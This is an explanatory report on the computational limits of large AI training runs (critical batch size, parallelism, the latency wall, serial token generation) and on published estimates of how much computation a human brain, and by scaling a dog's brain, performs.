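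improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + n/b)

Here b is the batch size, and n is the noise scale, which reflects how much the estimate varies from one sample of text to another. By this formula, doubling the batch makes each step about 1.8 times as effective if the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, 1.33 times if the two are equal, and only 1.05 times if the batch is ten times the noise scale. Researchers call the size at which the returns start to fall off the critical batch size, which equals n in this formula.

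The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because finer errors take more text to detect. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in OLMo models during training. It started close to zero, rose quickly and then levelled off in both the one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter models. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training produced a slightly better one-billion-parameter model in 43 percent fewer steps. Good scheduling can therefore remove a lot of the serial work, but not most of it.

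Training on more text also allows larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than the amount of text. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size follows a power of the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier result in which the exponent was 0.47. With that exponent, ten times as much text allows batches about 3 times as large and still requires about 3.4 times as many steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the number of tokens but hardly on model size. A larger model mostly adds work within each step, which more chips can share if they communicate quickly enough. But developers usually train larger models on more text, which adds steps.

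### Moving data and the latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can get before these limits matter. They considered four ways to divide the work, which developers usually combine:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups have to combine their results before every update.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The later chips would sit idle while they waited for the earlier ones, so developers feed the batch through in small pieces.
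- Tensor parallelism splits the tables within a layer. The chips have to share results after every one or two multiplications, which takes the most frequent communication.
- Expert parallelism applies to models in which each token uses only part of a layer, and puts the different parts on different chips.

Falcon-180B, for example, trained on 4,096 GPUs, with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8).

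The first obstacle is moving data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it has to use each number many times to avoid waiting for data. It can do this when it multiplies large tables of numbers, but dividing a job among more chips makes each chip's tables smaller. Halving the sides of two square tables cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip spends more of its time waiting. Moving data between chips causes similar delays.

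Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the efficiency of a three-month run on H100s to start falling at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Colossus, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. The leading machine of 2030 would do about 6 × 10²⁸ if it followed the trend Pilz and colleagues described (arithmetic). If that machine's chips and links were no better balanced than those of the H100, it would be past the point where adding chips becomes inefficient.

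A buyer can get past that point by wasting some of the hardware, but a second limit is absolute. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this "latency wall" as follows. A common rule is to train a model on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with P parameters and batches of B tokens then needs 20P/B steps. In each step, the data has to go forward through every layer and back again, with two multiplications per layer each way. If a multiplication and the message that follows it take at least a time t, a model with L layers needs at least 4Lt for each step. The whole run must fit into the time available, T, so

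(20P/B) × 4Lt ≤ T, or P ≤ TB/(80Lt)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the run has time for about 1.8 billion steps (calculated from these figures). Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained in three months, however many chips were used, has about 400 trillion parameters and would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

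Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that some of those assumptions are shaky. The limit on computing depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so modest errors have large effects. They assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly. With the exponent of 0.47, Epoch AI calculated that efficiency would start to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. A still more favourable rule, from the developer DeepSeek, would move that point to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered "rather optimistic". The later measurements in *Power Lines* support faster growth than they assumed, but an exponent fitted to small models may not hold for runs many thousands of times larger.

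Better hardware would also help, especially if latency and the connections between GPUs improved together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that cutting all latencies to a tenth would raise the efficient limit for ordinary models only to 10²⁹ FLOP. Making the connections between all GPUs as fast as those within a single machine would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and both changes together would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Latency is harder to improve, because it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware, according to Epoch AI.

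Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP about three years after its analysis, or around the end of 2027. Calculating from its own figures, a largest run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of four to five times a year, gives closer to four years. Developers may well run out of money before they approach the latency wall. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

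### Why language models write one token at a time

Training on a text is highly parallel because the whole text already exists. The model can predict every token at once, each from the real tokens before it. When a model writes, it has to produce each token before it can choose the next.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare training with generating text, using a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, a forward pass over the whole text takes 96 sequential steps, one for each layer. Generating a text of the same length takes 96 sequential steps for every token, or 3,145,728 in all.

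A company with more chips can serve more users at once, but this doesn't give any one user a faster answer. Splitting each layer among several chips does reduce latency, until communication between the chips takes up most of the time. Epoch AI puts the minimum at 9 microseconds for each of two multiplications per layer, so a 96-layer model would need at least 1.7 milliseconds per token, which allows at most about 580 tokens a second. People speak perhaps three words a second, so this is well over a hundred times faster than speech but far short of 10,000 times faster, although writing speed is only a rough stand-in for speed of thought.

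This ceiling can be raised. A model with fewer layers has fewer steps, and some chips avoid much of the delay. Liu and colleagues mention the Cerebras CS-3, which uses a whole wafer of silicon and keeps data close to the circuits that use it. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) describes speculative decoding, a way to get several tokens from one pass. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens one at a time, and the large model then checks them all at once. The saving depends on how often the small model's predictions are right.

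### Problems that more processors can't shorten

A better design may not remove the need for serial steps, such as writing one token at a time. Liu and colleagues argue that many problems can't be solved without a long series of steps. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

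They use Sudoku to illustrate the idea. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many blanks independently, so several players could share the work. In a hard one, each number depends on others that the player has to find first. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard one, but extra players speed up only the easy ones.

Formally, the limit depends on how the number of steps that must be done in sequence grows with the size of the problem. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly, like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while the network's width grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. They call a problem inherently serial if no such network exists. Designers can sometimes replace depth with width, but the width may have to grow exponentially, which soon becomes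 impractical.

One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a simple rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finding a cell's state after many steps seems to require computing every step in between. The same seems true of predicting where many colliding balls will end up.

A language model in which each token passes through a fixed number of layers can't solve large enough instances of such problems in a single pass. It can do better if it writes out its reasoning (chain of thought), because every token it writes adds another pass. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) on four sets of mathematics problems. With the same total number of tokens, one long chain did better than several short ones followed by a vote on the answer. They also cite a test in which a simulated humanoid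 learned to move. A network of eight layers, each 256 units wide, beat one of four layers, each 4,096 units wide. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that a longer chain or a deeper network is the only method that could work.

Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist, although most computer scientists believe they do. The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method might solve most cases that arise in practice, or give a close enough answer. They think mathematical questions are probably inherently serial, because each result can depend on earlier ones. But how serial a question is depends on its longest chain of dependent results, which may be short. Svete and Sabharwal, for example, show an expression that takes eleven steps if a program works through it one step at a time, but only three if it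 works out independent parts together.

Svete and Sabharwal also reach a different conclusion about diffusion models, which produce an answer by refining it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues prove that these repeated steps add almost no serial computing power if the model is well trained and the answer has a fixed size. Svete and Sabharwal study a version that starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. They derive a similar limit for a model that chooses blanks at random and predicts each one perfectly. But if the model can choose which blanks to fill first and go back to correct them, it can solve everything that a chain of thought can, with some extra work, and it solves parallel problems faster. This result applies to an ideal model, which training might not produce. It is also consistent with the main hypothesis, because the model still needs many rounds for a truly serial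 problem.

A simulated brain is like Rule 110 in that each neuron's state depends on the spikes that others fired a moment before. Unless someone finds a shortcut, simulating one second will take about a thousand successive exchanges of spikes, however many processors are used. Networks can easily handle that in real time, so for a dog's brain the harder problem is likely to be the amount of computing between exchanges.

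## How much computation does a mammal's brain perform?

Nearly all published estimates of brain computation are for the human brain, but the methods work for any mammal. Researchers can count the signals that pass between neurons, scale up the computation used by a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, or calculate how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. The estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations a second, and are far higher for simulations that follow individual molecules.

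### Counting signals

The most common method is to count the signals that arrive at synapses. For the human brain, Bostrom calculated

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second

He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as roughly one operation. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

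Bostrom's neuron count was slightly too high. Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion in 2009, which lowers the result by only 14 percent. Bostrom's estimate of the firing rate matters far more. In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The report puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, 100 to 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's figure.

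He relies mainly on evidence about energy, because every spike uses some and the brain's supply is limited. Lennie calculated in 2003 that this supply can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the human cortex. By Lennie's estimate, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire.

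With 86 billion neurons and Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's calculation gives between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (arithmetic). His original rate of 100 signals a second makes more sense as a description of a simple simulation. He notes that it corresponds to dividing time into steps of 10 milliseconds. A program that updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived, updates each one 100 times a second. Steps of one millisecond, which he thought fine enough for almost everything the brain does, would require ten times as many updates.

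Other researchers have made much the same calculation. Ralph Merkle got 10¹⁶ in 1989 by assuming 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 signals a second, and Max Tegmark got 10¹⁵ in 2017 by assuming one spike a second. Carlsmith found that estimates of this kind range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because of different assumptions about firing rates and numbers of synapses. Their rough agreement is not much evidence that the method is right, because they would all be wrong if counting spikes is a mistake.

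### From spikes to FLOP/s

The count of spikes still has to be converted into arithmetic. Carlsmith tries to work out how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail for the model to perform the brain's tasks. He calls this the mechanistic method, and adds up four costs:

total FLOP/s = signals at synapses + decisions to fire + learning + other kinds of signal

For signals at synapses, Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike is either there or not. He guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough.

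A real synapse is more complicated. Its effect on the receiving neuron builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations per spike to model that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations covers this and leaves some room for whatever else matters. Computing the signals at synapses then takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron fires might seem cheap by comparison, because a brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. But a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas it typically updates each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The total therefore depends on how complicated the neurons are. For 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith gives these examples:

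- A unit like those in artificial neural networks, with one operation every 10 milliseconds, requires 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- Eugene Izhikevich's model, which can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, uses 13 operations per millisecond and requires about 10¹⁵.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, uses 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond and requires about 10¹⁷.

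He suspects that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and thinks that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Some of the changes involved are so slow that they should add very little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) appear or disappear in two weeks. Synapses change strength faster. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each update may take three to five operations. The gradient methods used to train artificial networks roughly double or triple the computation needed to run one. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, but considers this one of the largest uncertainties in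 the estimate.

The brain also has signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses. Neurons release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells. These signals are slow, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptides. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and probably help to process information. But a glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the processing. Carlsmith concludes that these signals may well be important without adding much to the brain's total computation.

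His total, heavily rounded, is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the human brain can do, given the right software. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough to match a brain, even if a cleverer program could do so with far less computation. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying an old steel bridge in order to build a new one out of bricks. An engineer could find a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, but it wouldn't be the smallest possible number, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

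A single chip in xAI's Colossus has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one modern accelerator can already do the arithmetic of a human brain, and matching the top of his range would take a hundred. But he assumes the computer has all the memory and communication it needs, which a single chip does not have. Bostrom thought one byte of memory per synapse was reasonable. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,250 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A brain-scale machine may therefore need many chips to store the synapses, even if it needs only one for the computation.

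### How much detail matters

Some researchers think that figures like 10¹⁵ FLOP/s leave out most of what a neuron does. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, estimated in 2015 that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times more than Carlsmith's best guess. He included computations that might take place in dendrites, a neuron's receiving branches. Signals can interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, there were five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

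A 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues points to a similar total. They trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a very detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effects from the model neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was good enough.

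This result shows that one method of predicting a neuron's behavior takes a lot of computation, but other methods may take less. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably make the same predictions. Predicting every spike so exactly may also be unnecessary. And something that is hard to predict isn't necessarily doing much useful computation. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a single cortical neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. If it could learn to do that, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

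Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the subject, suggested a reason why dendrites might not add much computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, a simple model uses 1,000 operations to add them up and about 10 more to compute the response, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch processes its own 100 inputs before passing on a result, the branches use 10 × (100 + 10) operations and the cell body another 20, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can do more interesting things with only 11 percent more operations. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more processing points on the branches than there are inputs, so the number of operations can rise at most about elevenfold.

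The tree argument works well for a program that updates every input at every step. But Carlsmith's low figures depend on doing arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the program still has to update every branch a thousand times a second, having a hundred or more branches could make each neuron take a hundred times as much computation. So the argument weakens the case for 10²¹, but an estimate of 10¹⁵ could still be too low.

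Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computation whole brain emulation would need at different levels of detail. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. A model that represents populations of neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that simulates individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸. Simulating the chemistry inside cells would take 10²⁵, and simulating the random movements of single molecules 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants placed the necessary level somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computation they need.

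Carlsmith notes that the estimate for spiking neurons should be 10¹⁹ operations a second, not 10¹⁸, because it assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per synapse at each step, and 1,000 steps a second. Both numbers are well above his own range, mainly because the calculation updates every synapse at every step.

More detail can also make an estimate worse. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers tried to estimate the power of Nvidia's V100 chip by counting its transistors. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ of them, and each can switch about 10⁹ times a second. Counting each switch as one operation gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is too high because thousands of transistors work together to multiply two numbers. Neuroscientists who count synapses may be making the same mistake, since groups of thousands of neurons often seem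 to vary together in only about ten independent ways. But nobody knows how to correct for this without understanding what the neurons are doing.

### Scaling up from the retina

Researchers do know roughly what the retina does, and they can compare it with programs that do something similar. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Its best-known version is by Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain. Each one carries information about edges or movement in a small patch of the image, which the retina processes about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs used about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina would take

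1,000,000 fibres × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec estimated the retina's computation at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

That leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking instead of efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of about a thousand neurons.

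Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, checked his estimate for the human brain against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the figures agree. But nobody had measured how efficiently a brain plays chess, so if Deep Blue had been ten times faster or slower, a third or a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

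Moravec's factor of 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, is also doubtful. He took the retina to be less than a square centimetre in area, but Sarpeshkar gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres has only 3,750 times that volume, which would reduce Moravec's total to about 4 × 10¹² (arithmetic).

Volume may not be the right measure to compare. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which count is used, Moravec's estimate for the retina scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. He preferred volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two kinds of tissue are too different and preferred to count neurons.

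The figure of 1,000 MIPS may also be too low for the retina itself. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adjusts to a huge range of light levels, anticipates where a moving object is going and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Recent attempts to predict the spikes it sends to the brain have used artificial neural networks, which need far more computing. Carlsmith estimates that the network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for a whole retina, and that of Batty and colleagues (2017) about 10¹⁴. These are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling them up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

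Carlsmith puts little weight on those totals, with good reason. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition program, needs about half as much to identify the objects in ten colour pictures a second, each with about twenty times as many pixels. It probably has to do some of the retina's work to identify them. The larger figures may therefore be high because imitating the retina's spikes takes more computation than doing the retina's job.

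Even a perfect figure for the retina might not apply to the cortex. Bostrom argued that the cortex should be, if anything, less efficient. Evolution has had a long time to optimize a simple task like detecting edges, so he expected more redundancy in the areas that do higher-level thinking. Several retina experts whom Carlsmith consulted were also fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina. But signals in the retina travel almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. The retina also changes less with experience, so if learning takes a lot of computation, an estimate based on the retina will miss most of it.

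Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting from the visual cortex, which they can compare with image-recognition programs. These programs are about as accurate as people on some tests, and their internal activity helps to predict how neurons fire in monkeys. But the visual cortex does more than name objects. In mice, neurons there also respond to the animal's own movements. In a study of 307 neurons from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, what the animal was looking at explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Any estimate for the whole brain made this way depends on what share of the visual cortex an image-recognition program replaces, which is hard to determine.

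### What the brain's energy allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a limit on how much computing that can support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature (310 kelvin), this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second (arithmetic)

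In 2016, Sandberg used the same principle to get 1.6 × 10²². His figure for the minimum energy per bit, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is too low, apparently because he used a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. Correcting this makes little difference at this scale.

Carlsmith uses this limit as a ceiling, assuming that one FLOP can replace at least one of the brain's bit erasures. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Landauer's principle doesn't apply to reversible operations, which erase nothing, although few people think the brain relies on them. Partly because of this limit, he sees a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

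Given this ceiling, the most detailed simulations seem unnecessary. If following every molecule takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s, or even if following the chemistry takes 10²⁵, nearly all of that arithmetic must reproduce physical events that do no computing for the brain.

The brain probably operates far below this ceiling. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy physically required for the information they handle. If the same is true of the whole brain, dividing the ceiling by those factors gives a capacity of 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. This calculation is very rough, but its result falls within Carlsmith's range without relying on a synapse count.

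### Measuring communication instead

FLOP/s may be the wrong unit for a brain, since much of what a brain does is pass signals around. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, instead used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a network held in its memory. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the human brain runs at between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

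AI Impacts then looked at a few computers for which it had both TEPS and FLOP/s figures, and found an average of about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. A computer with the brain's TEPS and that ratio would have between 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic). Carlsmith calls this the communication method and says he hasn't checked such estimates closely.

The result gives little independent support for the higher part of his range, because most of it comes from the same numbers. AI Impacts puts the brain's synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and its average firing rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying the two low figures, and then the two high ones, gives exactly its range for TEPS. The only new input is the ratio taken from computers, which is equivalent to nearly 600 FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse.

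We have little reason to expect a brain to share that ratio. Computers are much better at arithmetic than at moving data, while a brain has a thousand or more connections per neuron and probably does much more communication for the same amount of arithmetic. If so, the conversion overestimates the brain's FLOP/s. The TEPS figure itself may be more useful, because a machine could have enough FLOP/s and still deliver spikes too slowly.

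### Why the estimates still disagree

The table gives the main results for the human brain. Some count instructions or bits instead of FLOP, but the gaps between the results are much larger than any difference between the units.

| Method | Main assumption | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count (Bostrom) | Each synapse carries 100 signals a second, at 5 bits each | 10¹⁷ |
| The same, with newer inputs (arithmetic) | 86 billion neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |
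| Mechanistic (Carlsmith) | Up to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse, and fairly simple neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Detailed dendrites (Dettmers; Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up) | Each neuron needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 1 to 2 × 10²¹ |
| Emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Depends on the level of detail, from groups of neurons to molecules | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ |
| Functional, from robot vision (Moravec) | The brain is worth 100,000 retinas | 10¹⁴ |
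| Functional, from neural networks | A program must predict the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy limit (arithmetic) | Erasing a bit costs the least energy that physics allows | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | Brains and computers have the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Better measurements would remove only part of the disagreement. Uncertainty about the number of synapses and the firing rate accounts for a factor of about 100, and the rest comes from how much arithmetic experts allow for each spike or neuron. Some experts start with a simple model that has worked reasonably well and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. As long as the evidence is thin, both groups can keep their original view.

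The obvious way to find out is to build a simplified brain and see whether it works, but so far this has proved too hard even for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986, but as of 2020 they had no simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. They couldn't measure enough of what the neurons were doing, which seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of computing power.

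More data might not be enough either. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns, but these didn't explain how the chip processes information.

AI researchers could narrow the range by writing a program that can do everything a person can, because its FLOP/s would be enough by definition, however real neurons work. Until then, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a reasonable central guess for the human brain, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Comparisons between species are safer. If modeling a synapse takes the same amount of computing in any mammal, a brain with a hundredth as many synapses, firing at the same rate, needs about a hundredth as much computing, whatever the amount per synapse.

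## How much computing would a dog's brain need?

A dog's brain has about 2.25 billion neurons, roughly a fortieth as many as a person's. Published estimates of the computing it would need are hard to find. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, for example, collects estimates for the human brain. The operation counts for dogs below therefore all come from applying an estimate made for another brain, or the formula behind it, to a count of a dog's neurons.

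### Counting the neurons

In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) counted the brain cells of two dogs, a golden retriever and a small mixed-breed. Both were pets, and their owners donated the brains after the dogs died naturally.

The team cut each brain in half, kept one half for later study and divided the other into the cortex, the cerebellum (which helps control movement) and everything else. They sliced each part and ground it up in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Nearly every brain cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei is a way to count cells. The researchers dyed the nuclei, shook the liquid to spread them evenly, and counted those in a few samples of at most a ten-thousandth of a millilitre. To find what share belonged to neurons, they checked at least 500 nuclei using an antibody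 that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons. In the dogs' cortex, neurons made up about 13 percent of the cells (arithmetic). The researchers then doubled the results to cover both halves of the brain.

The table gives the averages for the two dogs.

| Part of the brain | Mass | Neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, with its white matter and the hippocampus | 65.5 g | 528 million | 23% |
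| Cerebellum | 7.5 g | 1,677 million | 74% |
| Everything else | 13.5 g | 48 million | 2% |
| Whole brain | 86.5 g | 2,253 million | 100% |

These totals leave out the olfactory bulbs, which process smell, because the team didn't have them for the dogs. In a raccoon, the bulbs would have added less than 3 percent to the number of neurons.

The retriever weighed 32 kilograms and had a 114.5-gram brain with 627 million neurons in the cortex. The small dog weighed 7.45 kilograms and had a 58.4-gram brain with 429 million. The retriever's brain was therefore about twice as heavy but had only 46 percent more cortical neurons.

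Two dogs are enough to show roughly how many neurons a dog has, but not what is typical of the species or how the number varies by breed. The counting method has an error of less than 10 percent for each animal, so the difference between the dogs is probably real. It may not be due to their size, though, because laboratory mice with larger brains don't necessarily have more neurons. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives the weight of a dog's brain as 60 grams, which is close to the smaller of these two brains.

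Individual dogs can differ more than this pair did. *Dogs with idiopathic epilepsy and focal epileptic seizures lack hilar neuron loss* reports between 56,900 and 150,000 neurons in one small region of the hippocampus in seven epileptic dogs, a 2.6-fold range. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that three studies of the human cortex each found that some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The average for dogs could therefore be off by a factor of two, but that matters little because estimates of the computing per neuron differ by far more.

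### From neurons to operations

The easiest approach is to assume that a dog's brain needs as much computing for its size as a human brain does. Mahon's review gives this some support, since it found that pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex, have similar electrical properties and form similar circuits across mammals.

However, brain size can be measured by mass or by number of neurons. Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second for a human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram, so his estimate should shrink in proportion to mass for a dog's brain. Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s came from neurons and synapses, so it makes more sense to scale it by the number of neurons, either in the whole brain or only in the cortex, where people have about 16 billion.

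The remaining estimates start with the computing needed for one neuron. In Bostrom's formula, each neuron has 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries 100 signals a second at 5 bits each. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) cites 1.2 million FLOP/s for one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modeled neurons in much more detail. Its first model had about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex and ran on a supercomputer with a peak speed of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

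| Basis of the estimate | Calculation for a dog | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by brain mass | 10¹⁴ × 86 ÷ 1,500 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Carlsmith, by all neurons | 10¹⁵ × 2.25 ÷ 86 | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, by cortical neurons | 10¹⁵ × 0.528 ÷ 16 | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 2.25 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom's synapse formula | 2.25 × 10⁹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
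| First Blue Brain model, cortex only | 52,800 × 22.8 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

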